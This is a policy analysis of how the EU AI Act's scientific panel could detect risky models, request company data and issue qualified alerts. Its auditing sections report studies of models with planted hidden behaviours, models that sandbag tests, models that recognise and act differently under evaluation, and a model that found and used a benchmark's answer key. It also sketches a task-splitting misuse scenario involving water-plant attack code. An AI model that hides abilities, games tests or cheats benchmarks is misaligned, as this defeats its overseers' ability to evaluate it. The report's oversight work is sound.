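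To get a larger sample, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses each time. With ordinary chat, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The rate varied widely between behaviours. The agent found a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17 of 64.

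The best tool in that study reached 58.0% without using the model's internals. It had a second model write many varied openings, which the model under test then continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or altered the internals raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models and helped little or not at all on the others. A panel with query access wouldn't need the internals to use the best tool, but it would need to switch off the chat format, which a customer of a chat service usually can't do. Its success rate may therefore be closer to the 35.5%.

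Every model in AuditBench had a hidden behavior, so the study couldn't measure false alarms, which could badly damage the panel's reputation. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) did measure them. One team prepared five models, two that sandbagged (concealed an ability during a test) and three that didn't but had distracting quirks. The other team had 160 person-hours to tell them apart. When it could query the models and inspect their internals, it classified only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three of the others. Once it could train the models, it got two right. Training on a single worked example was enough to bring out the full ability of both sandbaggers, but it sometimes improved the other models too, which made them look like sandbaggers. Taylor and colleagues caution that one team of auditors and ten models,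 counting a trial round, can't support statistical guarantees.

Lamerton and Roger's experiment shows that queries can almost completely miss a planted behaviour. They trained small versions of the open model Qwen 2.5 to encourage extreme acts that would benefit a particular politician, but only with users who already seemed to hold extreme views. In the right circumstances, the models did this in about 70% of conversations. Five scripted query methods found nothing, even when the auditors knew which circumstances to look for. When the auditors lacked those details but knew the politician, the best method worked 17% of the time.

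Screening the training data worked much better. When one in eight training samples carried the loyalty, five of the seven samples that a monitoring model rated most worrying carried it. When only one in 32 did, one of the three samples rated most worrying carried it, which Lamerton and Roger consider enough to start an investigation. They add that an attacker could disguise the data better than they did. They did not test methods that use the model's internals.

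All of these studies used models far weaker than today's, and the auditing agent in AuditBench ran on a small one, Claude Haiku 4.5. Stronger auditors would probably find more, but stronger models may hide more, and it's hard to guess which effect is larger. Still, access to the training data seems especially valuable, and the panel can't get it by itself. A tip from an employee about whom a model favours would also help, because it could make an almost hopeless search feasible, though still difficult.

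### Models that recognise tests

A tester also needs the model to behave as it would with real users, and frontier models are increasingly good at noticing tests. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations and asked which were which. They measured how often a model rated a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each closed model family the newest scored highest.

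A model may be able to spot a test when asked without thinking about it unprompted, and outsiders can't easily see whether it does. When Anthropic tested whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, it found signs in the model's internals that Claude suspected a test 16% of the time (Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* describes the method, which turns activations into readable text). Claude never mentioned this suspicion, so a panel member reading only its outputs would have missed it. The corresponding figure for real conversations was under 1%, according to *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026).

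Evidence is mixed on whether recognising a test changes what a model does. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one experiment in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which this had at most small effects on open-weight models' answers. In *SayDo* (2026), which tests how safely models control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks where it suspected a test and 39% of those where it didn't. The suspicion may not have caused this gap, since an obviously dangerous task may both look more like a test and make a model more careful.

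The effect may be larger for the newest models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports that in 43% of audit transcripts the model's internals suggested that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates whether those choices became safer or less safe, or by how much. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), at least one outside evaluator has declined to give any alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

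Vishwarupe and colleagues offer a way to decide which claims about a model still hold if it behaves differently when tested. They define the evaluation differential as the rate of a behaviour in test-like settings minus its rate in settings like real use. In their example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, below a safety limit of 10%. If being tested suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the rate in real use is 25%, which is above the limit. Averaging more test runs doesn't help, because the average contains no information about the difference between the two settings.

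A claim that a model can do something is much more reliable. GPT-6.2 Astra may well have known that Zero Energy was a test, but it still got into the network. The main exception is a test that a model can pass by cheating. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe how Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was taking a web-research benchmark called BrowseComp, then found the answer key and used it. When deciding whether to issue an alert, a panel might check successes for shortcuts and be wary of any reassuring rate.

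The panel can do some of this checking with queries alone. Li and colleagues designed their benchmark to work through an ordinary programming interface, so panel members could measure how easily a model recognises their own tests and rewrite the obvious ones. They could also give a model the same task in an artificial setting and a natural one, and compare the results. If the behaviour differs, they have learned something important without seeing the model's internals. Matching behaviour is harder to interpret, because the model may treat both versions as tests or may behave the same way whether or not it is being tested.

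### Estimating training compute

An alert that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class may turn on the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations. Anyone who knows two numbers can make a decent estimate of a model's training compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. For each token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much computation, or four more operations, which brings the total to about six operations per parameter for each token.

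In 2024, Meta published both numbers for Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is nearly four times the threshold. A fairly large error in either number would therefore not change the conclusion.

The method fails when a provider publishes neither the parameter count nor the number of training tokens, as is common for closed frontier models. Suppose an outsider knows only that a model has between 50 and 500 billion parameters and was trained on between 5 and 30 trillion tokens (both ranges are invented). The compute estimate then runs from 1.5 × 10^24 to 9 × 10^25, a 60-fold range that includes the threshold. An outsider can get hints about a model's size from its speed and price, but a company can sell at a loss or run the model on faster chips.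 Multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the length of the training run also gives an estimate, but those numbers are usually private too.

Even the parameter count can mislead, because many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. A model with 600 billion parameters that uses 40 billion per token and trains on 15 trillion tokens would need about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, well under the threshold. An outsider who used the full 600 billion would get 5.4 × 10^25, well over it. The formula also leaves out most of the later training by trial and error, which can be a large part of the total for models that reason at length.

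Open-weight models are easier to assess, because anyone who downloads one can count its parameters. The panel could then calculate how many training tokens would take the model over the threshold. For a model that uses all of its 70 billion parameters for every token, that number is about 24 trillion, so the panel would only need to find out whether the developer used that many.

Uncertainty about training compute may not matter much for the largest frontier models, since even a low estimate is likely to be above the 10^25 threshold. It matters more for smaller models near the threshold, including those that are more capable than their own training compute suggests because they learned from a larger model's outputs. The Commission can also judge a model by its capabilities, so a panel member would probably do better to test those than to argue about a compute estimate that the provider can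 correct from its own records.

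## Asking for company information through the AI Office

Panel members who need a company's own records, such as usage logs or internal test results, can ask the European Commission to demand them from the company. Articles 15 to 17 of the Commission's Implementing Regulation set out the procedure for making this "request for assistance".

The panel may not have asked for company information through the AI Office yet. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page, last updated on 5 November 2026, mentions no request for assistance. This is weak evidence, because the AI Office does not have to report such requests to the public, only to the AI Board, which represents EU governments.

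### The steps and how long they take

At least 20 of the 60 members must authorise the rapporteur's request. An alert needs 31 votes, so a minority can look for evidence before the majority sees a need for it. Twenty is still a lot of people to persuade, and the members first met in person only on 23 November, according to the European Commission. The panel's rules of procedure can include a silence procedure, which counts members who don't object as agreeing. That might help if it can be used for authorisations.

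The request must name the rapporteur and contributors, state its purpose, and show two things:

- that a refusal would prevent the rapporteur from carrying out the task
- that the amount, scope, level of detail and type of information go no further than the task requires

The AI Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. If it thinks so, it "may" prepare a decision for the Commission to send the provider a request for information. Otherwise it must give the panel its reasons for refusing. Even when the panel has made a good case, the Commission "may" send a request but doesn't have to, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*, an online copy of the provision as of July 2026.

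The Office has two weeks to process a request, starting when the request is complete. The Office can ask for more information at any time before it decides, and the request then counts as incomplete until the answer arrives. The Regulation does not limit how often the Office can do this. Most of the other steps have no fixed deadline, as the table shows. The last column gives an invented but fairly ordinary case.

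| Step | Who acts | Time limit | Days in this example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Appoint a rapporteur** | Commission, after consulting the chair | None | 7 |
| **Authorise the request** | 20 of the 60 members | None in the Regulation | 14 |
| **Assess the request** | AI Office | Two weeks once complete | 31 |
| **Send it to the provider** | Commission | None | 7 |
| **Reply** | Provider | Set in each request | 21 |
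| **Give the rapporteur access** | AI Office | None | 5 |

The assessment takes 31 days because the Office asks a question on day 10, the rapporteur takes a week to answer, and the Office then uses its full two weeks. The whole process takes 85 days, even with nobody obstructing it. The provider might well have released a newer model by then.

Even after the provider replies, the rapporteur can't see the information until they declare that they will use it only for the stated purpose and describe how they will keep it confidential. The Office can still refuse access if it sees a foreseeable risk to data security or confidentiality, which would leave the panel without an answer the Office already has.

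The Regulation provides no way to appeal a refusal. A rapporteur can narrow the request and try again, or the panel can issue an alert based on the evidence it already has.

### When members start an alert themselves

Members can start an alert on their own initiative, but under Article 15(2) of the Regulation only an appointed rapporteur can make a request for assistance. Under Article 7(2), the Commission "may" appoint a rapporteur but is not required to. Members could therefore start an alert without any of them being entitled to ask for company information.

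Panel experts can probably request company information through the AI Office once the Commission has appointed a rapporteur for their alert. A request can support any of the panel's tasks under Article 68(3), and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 68* lists alerting the AI Office as one of them. The rules on pay also suggest this. They limit fees to tasks that the AI Office requested, which would be unnecessary if rapporteurs worked only on requested tasks.

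Article 19(4) provides some evidence on the other side. The secretariat appoints a rapporteur after the Office has decided to act on an alert, which suggests that the drafters didn't expect every alert to have one already. This evidence isn't very strong, though, because that rapporteur has a different job, which is to advise the Commission on what measures to take.

The rules also contain two drafting errors. Article 7 has the Commission appoint rapporteurs, while Article 15 refers to a rapporteur appointed by the secretariat. Article 91 mentions the panel's tasks "under Article 68(2)", but that paragraph lists the experts' qualifications, and the tasks are in Article 68(3). The amendments of July 2026 did not correct this. A provider's lawyers could raise either point, although a court would probably look at what the rules were meant to do.

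In practice, the Commission could prevent a request by not appointing a rapporteur. The Office must give reasons when it refuses a request, but the Regulation doesn't require the Commission to explain why it hasn't appointed a rapporteur.

The requirement that a refusal would prevent the panel from doing its task may be a bigger obstacle. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel needs only "reason to suspect" a concrete, identifiable risk to issue an alert. If members already have that, they don't need company data, so a refusal wouldn't prevent the alert. If they don't have it, the request may look speculative. On a very strict reading, hardly any request in support of an alert would qualify.

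A rapporteur can probably get around this by describing the task as deciding whether an alert is justified. Outside tests may show what a model can do but not whether the danger is concrete or reaches EU level, and the company's records could settle that. The Office would have good reason to accept this argument, since it would otherwise receive more alerts based on weak evidence.

The panel could also issue the alert first and leave the Office to investigate. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Office can then evaluate the model. The Commission can appoint panel members to carry out the evaluation, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. This could produce much better evidence than a set of documents, but only after a majority of the panel had formally backed the suspicion.

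### Trade secrets and confidentiality

Article 91 has no exception that lets providers withhold trade secrets. Secrecy matters instead when the Office decides whether to request information and when officials and experts handle the reply.

The main confidentiality rule, *Article 78* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), requires everyone who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" to assess the risk and use their powers, and must delete it once they no longer need it.

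Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 favours companies, because regulators face a high and undefined threshold while a company can often block access just by asserting confidentiality. The concern is reasonable, but the post partly misreads the article. It treats strict necessity as a test for disclosing information, whereas the article applies it to what authorities may request. Article 78 also lists the effective implementation of the Act, including investigations, among the things confidentiality should protect. The article therefore allows the AI Office to help the panel if it wants to, though a cautious Office could cite trade secrets to refuse almost any request. It is too early to know how the Office will act.

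Even if the Office is generous, the limits on handling a company's reply will affect the panel. Only the rapporteur and two contributors could see the reply, so the other 57 members would have to vote on any alert without seeing it. Access is also temporary, though the rapporteur can ask for an extension. A rapporteur who wanted to compare a model's misuse figures with those of its successor a year later might no longer have access to the first set. The Commission publishes the panel's opinions except where doing so would disclose trade secrets, so the public may see a conclusion without the numbers behind it.

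A rapporteur can avoid some of these problems by asking for less sensitive information. For example, the number of accounts a company closed in October is much less valuable to a competitor than the company's source code, and often more useful to the panel.

### Knowing what to ask for

The rapporteur has to precisely describe information they have never seen. Researchers who study online platforms have the same difficulty. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reports a talk in which Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS said researchers have to imagine what non-public data a platform might hold. Platforms must publish catalogues of their data, but Weller called these underdeveloped and highly superficial.

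The panel doesn't even get a list of the information a company holds. It can infer some of what exists, because the Code specifies what a Model Report must contain and system cards often mention particular tests.

Companies can also interpret a request for "data" narrowly. Annabell (2026) points out in *Regulating a floating signifier* that the EU's platform rules never define the term, and argues that companies narrow it to aggregated, anonymised and predefined datasets. An AI company asked for "data on misuse" could likewise send one total per month and claim to have answered.

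Suppose some panel members find that a released model will write code to attack the control systems of water plants if they split the job into small, harmless-looking steps. It works in all 60 of their attempts. They now want to know whether the provider's monitoring catches people who do this. A vague request might read:

> Please provide all information on the model's cybersecurity risks, including safety tests, usage logs and internal communications since its release.

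A precise request about the same risk might read:

> The rapporteur must decide whether to propose an alert about attacks on water plants. The 60 conversations in the annex show that the model can write the attack code, but not whether the provider's monitoring would stop a real attacker. We have found no public source that shows this. For 1 September to 30 November 2026, we request:
>
> 1. whether the monitoring flagged each conversation in the annex, and what the provider then did
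> 2. the weekly number of other conversations that the monitoring flagged for this kind of attack, and how many came from the EU
> 3. the titles and dates of the provider's own tests of this monitoring
>
> We do not request users' names or messages, source code, or the monitoring's detection rules.

The vague request would probably fail both conditions. Much of the information it covers has nothing to do with water plants, so the rapporteur couldn't show that the task depends on that information, and the request is plainly wider than necessary. The Office would most likely ask for more detail, which would delay the start of the two weeks.

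Even if the Office approved a vague request, the provider could reply with a handful of documents or ten thousand pages, and it would be hard to prove that anything was missing. A provider risks a fine for an incomplete answer, but that threat works only if someone can tell whether the answer is complete. If the provider accounts for only 50 of the 60 conversations in the precise request, it is clear that ten are missing.

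The first two items are also far more informative together than separately. If the monitoring catches a share *c* of these conversations and has flagged *n* of them, the true number is about *n* / *c*. Suppose the provider reports 400 flagged conversations over the three months:

- If it also flagged 54 of the members' 60 attempts, *c* is 0.9. There were about 444 such conversations, and it missed about 44.
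- If it flagged only 15 of the 60, *c* is 0.25. There were about 1,600, and it missed about 1,200.

This estimate is rough because it assumes that real attackers write much as the panel members did and that none of the 400 flags is a false alarm. Still, the panel would reach very different conclusions in the two cases, and it couldn't tell which case it faced from the figure of 400 alone.

Because the request is precise, a provider could answer all three items truthfully without mentioning, for example, that another of its products has no such monitoring. The request includes the third item, a list of test titles, partly for this reason. The list gives away few secrets and may show the rapporteur what to ask next, although a follow-up would probably mean starting the procedure again.

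### How much four requests a year can cover

Suppose the panel can make four requests a year, each about one provider and one area of risk. With six providers and five risk areas, there are 30 combinations, so the panel can look into at most 4, or 13%, each year. These numbers are illustrative, but any plausible ones would leave most combinations unexamined.

The panel's choice of which four combinations to ask about matters a lot. Suppose three of the 30 combinations have a hidden serious problem, and a request always reveals a problem if there is one. If the panel chose four at random, it would find an average of 4 × 3/30 = 0.4 problems a year, with a 36% chance of finding at least one.

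Now suppose the panel has good leads, such as an incident, a worrying outside test or a tip from an employee, and these point to five combinations, two of which have a problem. If the panel aimed four requests at those five, it would find 4 × 2/5 = 1.6 problems on average, four times as many as by choosing at random. It would be certain to find at least one, since only one of the five would go unexamined.

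But coverage is still 13%, and the panel still misses the third problem because it has no lead to follow. Leads are also likely to be scarcer for manipulation and internal models than for hacking, so targeted requests would help least in the areas where public information is most limited.

The rules seem to prevent random spot checks, because a rapporteur who picked a provider at random would struggle to show that the request was necessary. If such checks were allowed, the panel could use one of the four requests on a combination chosen at random from the other 25. This would lower the average number of problems found from 1.6 to 1.24, but it may be worthwhile if the chance of a surprise check makes companies more careful.

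Putting the same question to several providers looks more promising. If the panel asked all six about a different risk area in each of four rounds, it would cover 24 of the 30 combinations of provider and risk area, or 80%. The Regulation refers to a request to "a provider", so the rapporteur might have to file six requests and justify each one, but nothing appears to prevent filing them together.

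The AI Office has itself requested information from more than one company at a time. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says the office sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August 2026, and Euronews reported in October on its requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Still, six requests at once would be a lot of extra work for a small office.

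### What happened to researchers who asked platforms for data

The EU has already tried a similar arrangement. Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, lets approved researchers get non-public data from the largest platforms and search engines to study systemic risks. The researchers can't demand the data themselves. They apply to a national regulator, which vets them and, as Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) explains, acts as an intermediary with the company. (Coimisiún na Meán is the Irish regulator, which handles most applications because most of the big platforms have their EU base in Ireland.)

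Researchers could apply for data access from 28 October 2025. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). At about the same time, a Commission official said that no researcher had yet obtained access, though regulators were getting closer to granting it (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026). In mid-September, more than ten months after applications opened, there was still no approval, according to Bruns's account of Weller's talk.

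Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don’t succeed*, give an unusually frank account of one refusal. Their team of two computer scientists and a legal scholar applied on the first day for TikTok data, prompted by the Romanian presidential election of 2024. The refusal came on 19 February 2026, after about 80 working days. They had failed five of seven conditions:

- They hadn't proved their status as researchers, because they sent documents in the wrong language.
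- They hadn't said enough about their independence from commercial interests.
- They hadn't shown that they could keep the data secure and confidential.
- They hadn't justified the data and time periods they wanted.
- They hadn't explained what they would publish, given the need to protect personal data.

Two of the three had already taken part in a pilot project on how the route would work. Their main lesson was that they had written something like a grant application but needed a legal document that could survive a court challenge. They also regretted applying before the regulators had issued guidance. The Irish guidance was out by 20 February, the day after they were refused, according to MLex's *Irish regulator clarifies application process for DSA researcher data access* (2026).

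The panel should have an easier time than applicants to the platform regulators. The Commission has already checked its members' qualifications and interests, and they deal with one regulator, which has two weeks to decide instead of 80 working days. But the fourth condition, on justifying the data and time periods, is very close to what a rapporteur has to show, and the rapporteur must also describe how they will protect the information. Most panel members are also academics, and could easily make the same mistake about what kind of document to write. The platform regulators also go back to applicants over several rounds, and the AI Office could do the same using its power to ask for more information.

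Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* explains that in Ireland, once platform researchers are approved, the regulator sends the platform a reasoned request. The platform can challenge the request or seek to amend it, and mediation may follow before anyone sees data. Article 91 of the AI Act sets out no amendment or mediation stage. It only lets the Office hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before sending a request. That dialogue could speed up the process by clearing up misunderstandings, or it could slow it down.

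The Commission's enforcement on data access has so far concerned a separate duty, in force since 2023, to give researchers access to public data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for breaches that included obstructing researchers (Marsh and Seiling, 2026, *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*). According to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*, X obstructed them through restrictive eligibility rules, delayed reviews, tight quotas and a block on scraping (collecting data automatically from web pages). In July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan to comply, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). AliExpress avoided a fine by making commitments.

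X's case took about three years from the start of the duty to an approved plan, and it concerned data that was already public. An AI company resisting a request for its usage logs would have stronger arguments for secrecy, and even a one-year delay would probably last longer than the model stayed in use.

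## Drafting, voting on and handling a qualified alert

A majority of the panel's members can send the AI Office a qualified alert as soon as they have reason to suspect a risk, without waiting for company data. The Office then has two weeks to act on the alert or close it. The Office can use nearly all the same powers without an alert, and no rule clearly requires it to explain why it closed one.

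### The two grounds for an alert

Article 90 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's online copy, allows an alert if the panel has reason to suspect either of two things:

- a general-purpose AI model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level"
- a model meets the conditions in Article 51 for the systemic-risk class

The article doesn't define "reason to suspect". It must mean more than a hunch, since an alert has to set out facts and reasons, but it probably doesn't mean "more likely than not". The best evidence is the wording of the European Commission's *Article 93*, which lets the Commission ask a provider to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The drafters could have used that phrase for alerts too, but chose a weaker one. A high threshold would also be self-defeating, because the panel would have to prove in advance what the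 evaluation is supposed to find out.

"Concrete identifiable risk" most naturally means that the panel can name the model, the harm and how the harm would come about. "This model writes working code for attacking the control systems of water plants" is concrete enough, whereas "This model could be misused by hackers" is too vague. The risk from the water plant model is at Union level if plants in several EU countries use those systems. The harm need not have happened yet, since an agent that has hacked only American companies could presumably attack European ones next. The AI Office does care where harm has occurred, though, and asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether their incidents had affected the EU.

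Article 90 refers to "a" model, so it is poorly suited to dangers that build up across the industry. If all new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor, the panel would have to name particular models in an alert or raise the trend in an ordinary opinion.

The second ground concerns classification and doesn't require the panel to show any danger. If the alert leads the Commission to add the model to the class, the provider takes on extra duties, as the Future of Life Institute explains. This ground matters little for the largest frontier models, which are already in the class, but it could matter for a smaller model that proves surprisingly capable.

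Both grounds may apply to a dangerous model outside the class. The first ground covers any general-purpose model, but the Office can evaluate a model for systemic risk only if it is in the class. The panel should therefore invoke both grounds, so that the Commission can classify the model and then evaluate it.

### What to put in an alert

An alert must contain at least:

- the provider's point of contact
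- the relevant facts and the panel's reasons
- any other information the panel considers relevant, including what it has gathered itself

The panel could meet these requirements without stating how confident it is or considering whether it might be wrong. A sound alert would do both. Take the earlier example of the water plants, and suppose that the members have not yet obtained any company data. Their alert might read:

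> We suspect attackers can use this model to write working code against the control systems of water plants in at least nine EU countries, and that the provider's monitoring does not stop them in time. The model wrote the code in all 60 of our attempts, once we had split the job into small steps. Engineers ran ten of the programs on a test bench, and eight worked. The conversations and test results are in the annex. We could be wrong because the provider may catch most people who try this, real plants may have protections our test bench lacked, or attackers may be able to get equally good code elsewhere, in which case the model adds little to the risk. We think there is about a one in three chance that the risk is real. The provider's monitoring records for our 60 conversations would help us most in settling this. If the provider flagged more than 50 and acted within a day, we would expect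 to withdraw this alert. If it flagged fewer than 20, we would be much more worried.

The provider will raise the rival explanations anyway, so the panel loses little by listing them and saves the Office some work. The last paragraph is probably the most useful, because in it the panel specifies what the Office should ask for and commits in advance to how it will interpret the answer.

### How sure the panel needs to be

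The "one in three" comes from a calculation with invented numbers. Suppose there are 1,000 suspicions of this kind, of which 50, or 5%, are correct, and the panel tests every model. It gets a result as bad as 60 out of 60 for 80% of the correct suspicions (40) and 8% of the mistaken ones (76), so the result is ten times as likely if the risk is real. Of the 116 suspicions with such a result, 40 are correct, or about 34%.

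Now the provider's records arrive, and they show that its monitoring flagged only 15 of the 60 conversations. Suppose such a poor result is five times likelier if the risk is real (50% against 10%). About 20 correct suspicions and 8 mistaken ones remain, and the probability rises to 72%. The same calculation is quicker with odds, which are multiplied by how many times likelier the evidence is if the risk is real:

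1 : 19 → 10 : 19 (34%) → 50 : 19 (72%)

The second piece of evidence has its full effect only if it adds something new. Another 60 conversations with the model would mostly repeat the first result and barely change the odds. The provider's records help because they concern the other half of the claim, whether anyone stops the attackers. The result also depends heavily on the prior. With a prior of 1% instead of 5%, the same evidence would raise the probability to only 9% and then 34%.

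Whether 34% is enough depends on what the Office would do in response. Let *c* be the harm done by acting when there is no real risk, and *m* the harm done by failing to act when there is one. Acting is worthwhile on average if the probability of a real risk is above *c* / (*c* + *m*). If missing a real risk does 20 times as much harm as a needless inquiry, the threshold for an inquiry is 1/21, or about 5%, and 34% is easily enough. Mistakenly forcing a model off the market does much more harm than a needless inquiry. If it does as much harm as leaving a dangerous model on sale, the threshold is 50%. At 34%, about two in three of the models withdrawn would have been safe in this respect.

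Whether to fine the provider is a separate question, because even at 72% the panel would only have good evidence of a risk, not evidence that the provider broke the law.

### False alarms and missed risks

If the panel waited for better evidence, it would send fewer mistaken alerts but miss more real risks. The table continues the example of 1,000 suspicions.

| When the panel sends an alert | Correct alerts | False alarms | Real risks missed |
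|---|---|---|---|
| **On every suspicion** | 50 | 950 | 0 |
| **After a bad result in its own tests** | 40 | 76 | 10 |
| **Only if company data also looks bad** | 20 | 8 | 30 |

The middle row is the best choice only if a false alarm does fairly little harm. A false alarm takes up the Office's staff time, inconveniences the provider, and could hurt the provider's reputation if the alert leaked. It may also reduce the panel's influence, because officials who have closed four alerts in a row will probably read the fifth less carefully.

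Members could become too cautious about issuing alerts, because everyone involved knows about a false alarm while a dropped suspicion leaves little trace. A missed risk could be far more harmful than a false alarm, but people may not connect it with the panel. In this example, about two in three alerts in the middle row would be mistaken even if the panel did its job perfectly, so a closed alert would not by itself be evidence of poor work.

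### The vote

The European Commission's Implementing Regulation, which sets the panel's working rules, requires "at least a simple majority of the members" for an alert. With 60 members, that means 31 votes whatever the turnout. If 12 members don't vote, the alert needs 31 of the remaining 48, or 65%. If 20 don't vote, it needs 78%. Not voting because of travel or a conflict of interest therefore has the same effect as voting no.

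Under a silence procedure, the 12 silent members would instead count as agreeing, so votes from only 19 of the other 48 (40%) would be enough to pass the alert. It is unclear whether the panel could use this procedure for alerts. A provider might reasonably argue that a member who missed an email has not made a decision.

Members also need to agree on what they are voting about. The legal test is whether there is reason to suspect the risk, not whether it is probably real. Suppose all 60 members think there is a 34% chance that the risk is real. The alert could pass unanimously under the legal test, but it would fail by 60 votes to none if members voted on whether the risk is probably real.

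#### Voting on evidence that most members haven't seen

If the evidence came through a request for assistance, at most three members have seen it, so at least 28 of the 31 votes must come from members who haven't. The confidentiality rule has no exception for fellow members, so the rapporteur may not be free to tell them even that the monitoring flagged 15 of 60 conversations.

The rapporteur could perhaps say that the reply had strengthened the case. Suppose the other members believe the rapporteur would say this in 80% of cases where the risk is real and in 20% of cases where it isn't. The statement would then be four times as likely if the risk is real, so it should raise their estimate from 34% to about 68%. But this increase depends entirely on their trust in the rapporteur, whose statement they can't check against the data.

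The panel's rules of procedure, which the European Commission has to publish, could deal with this problem. But the Commission's page on the panel, last updated on 5 November 2026, includes the members' declarations and no rules. The official account of the meeting on 23 November doesn't mention any either. The Advisory Forum, a separate body that represents companies and civil society, adopted its own rules on 16 November, according to Uuk. So there seems to be no public rule on how panel members should treat evidence they can't see.

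The members may be able to avoid the problem in many cases by voting on the public evidence alone. The Office already holds the provider's reply, so it could combine the two. This works only if the public evidence gives the members reason to suspect a risk.

### Two weeks at the AI Office

The panel sends an alert through a secure online interface, which must also let the panel correct, change or withdraw the alert. The Regulation doesn't specify whether a change needs another vote.

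The Office has two weeks to process an alert. As with a request for assistance, the two weeks start only once the panel has answered any questions from the Office. If the Office asked a question on day 13 and the panel took ten days to reply, the Office might not decide until day 37.

Under Article 19, the Office puts such questions to "the requesting member", but a majority of the panel issues an alert, so there is no requesting member. The drafters probably copied the phrase from the rules on requests for assistance. The panel can avoid confusion by naming someone in the alert to answer questions.

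At the end of the two weeks, the Office must either launch a measure under Articles 91 to 93 or close the alert. The rules have no provision for keeping an alert open to see what happens. Two weeks is far too short to evaluate a frontier model properly, given that the UK's AI Security Institute took five months to build its hardest test network, but the Office only has to decide whether to launch a measure. A single request for information counts as one, and would probably be the right response to the water-plant alert.

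The Office must also inform the AI Board before it launches a measure and consult the Board before an evaluation. Uuk reports that the Board met on 18 November and expects to meet next in early March. Waiting for a meeting could delay an evaluation by months. The Office can presumably consult the Board in writing, although Article 92 doesn't set out how.

### From a first question to a fine

The possible measures differ greatly in how much the Commission has to establish first.

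| Measure | Main condition |
|---|---|
| **Request for information** | The information is needed to assess the alert or the provider's compliance |
| **Evaluation of the model** | A systemic risk to investigate, or too little information to judge compliance |
| **Request to reduce the risk** | An evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" |
| **Restriction, withdrawal or recall** | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" |
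| **Fine** | The provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently |

An evaluation can overcome many of the limits of outside testing, because the Commission can demand access to the model and its source code. More detailed rules on access, outside experts and fines entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The law firm CMS noted that the draft rules also covered model weights and hosting infrastructure.

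Before the Commission appoints panel members to carry out an evaluation, it must check whether the appointment would affect their impartiality in any panel task they already have. If it would, they must give up that task. The rapporteur who knows a case best might therefore have to choose between advising the panel on it and testing the model.

Article 92, in the European Commission's copy, lets the Office evaluate a model for systemic risk "in particular" after an alert, so the Office can also act without an alert. An alert's main legal effect is to force a decision. It may also help the Office justify asking about a risk when nobody yet suspects the provider of breaking a rule, since Article 90 lets the Office use its powers to assess "the matter".

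Oddly, on a literal reading, the Commission needs an evaluation before it can ask a provider to reduce a risk, but not before it can ask the provider to take the model off the market. A court would probably still expect strong evidence for such a drastic step, because EU measures have to be proportionate.

Many cases may end in a settlement instead. A provider can offer commitments, such as better monitoring for attacks on water plants, and the Commission can make them binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. The three panel members appointed to advise on measures could comment on the offer, but the panel has no vote on it.

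The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The provider must have a chance to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Commission can also fine a provider for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, even if the suspected risk turns out not to exist. This makes a provider's reply somewhat more trustworthy than a voluntary statement, provided someone has the time and skill to check it.

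#### Whether the Office has enough people

Few people are available to do that checking. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, cites a New York Times report that the AI safety unit has about 40 people. This may well be the same team that Stan counted in July as having 36. If each evaluation occupied six people for three months (invented figures), three simultaneous evaluations would occupy half of a 36-person team for that time.

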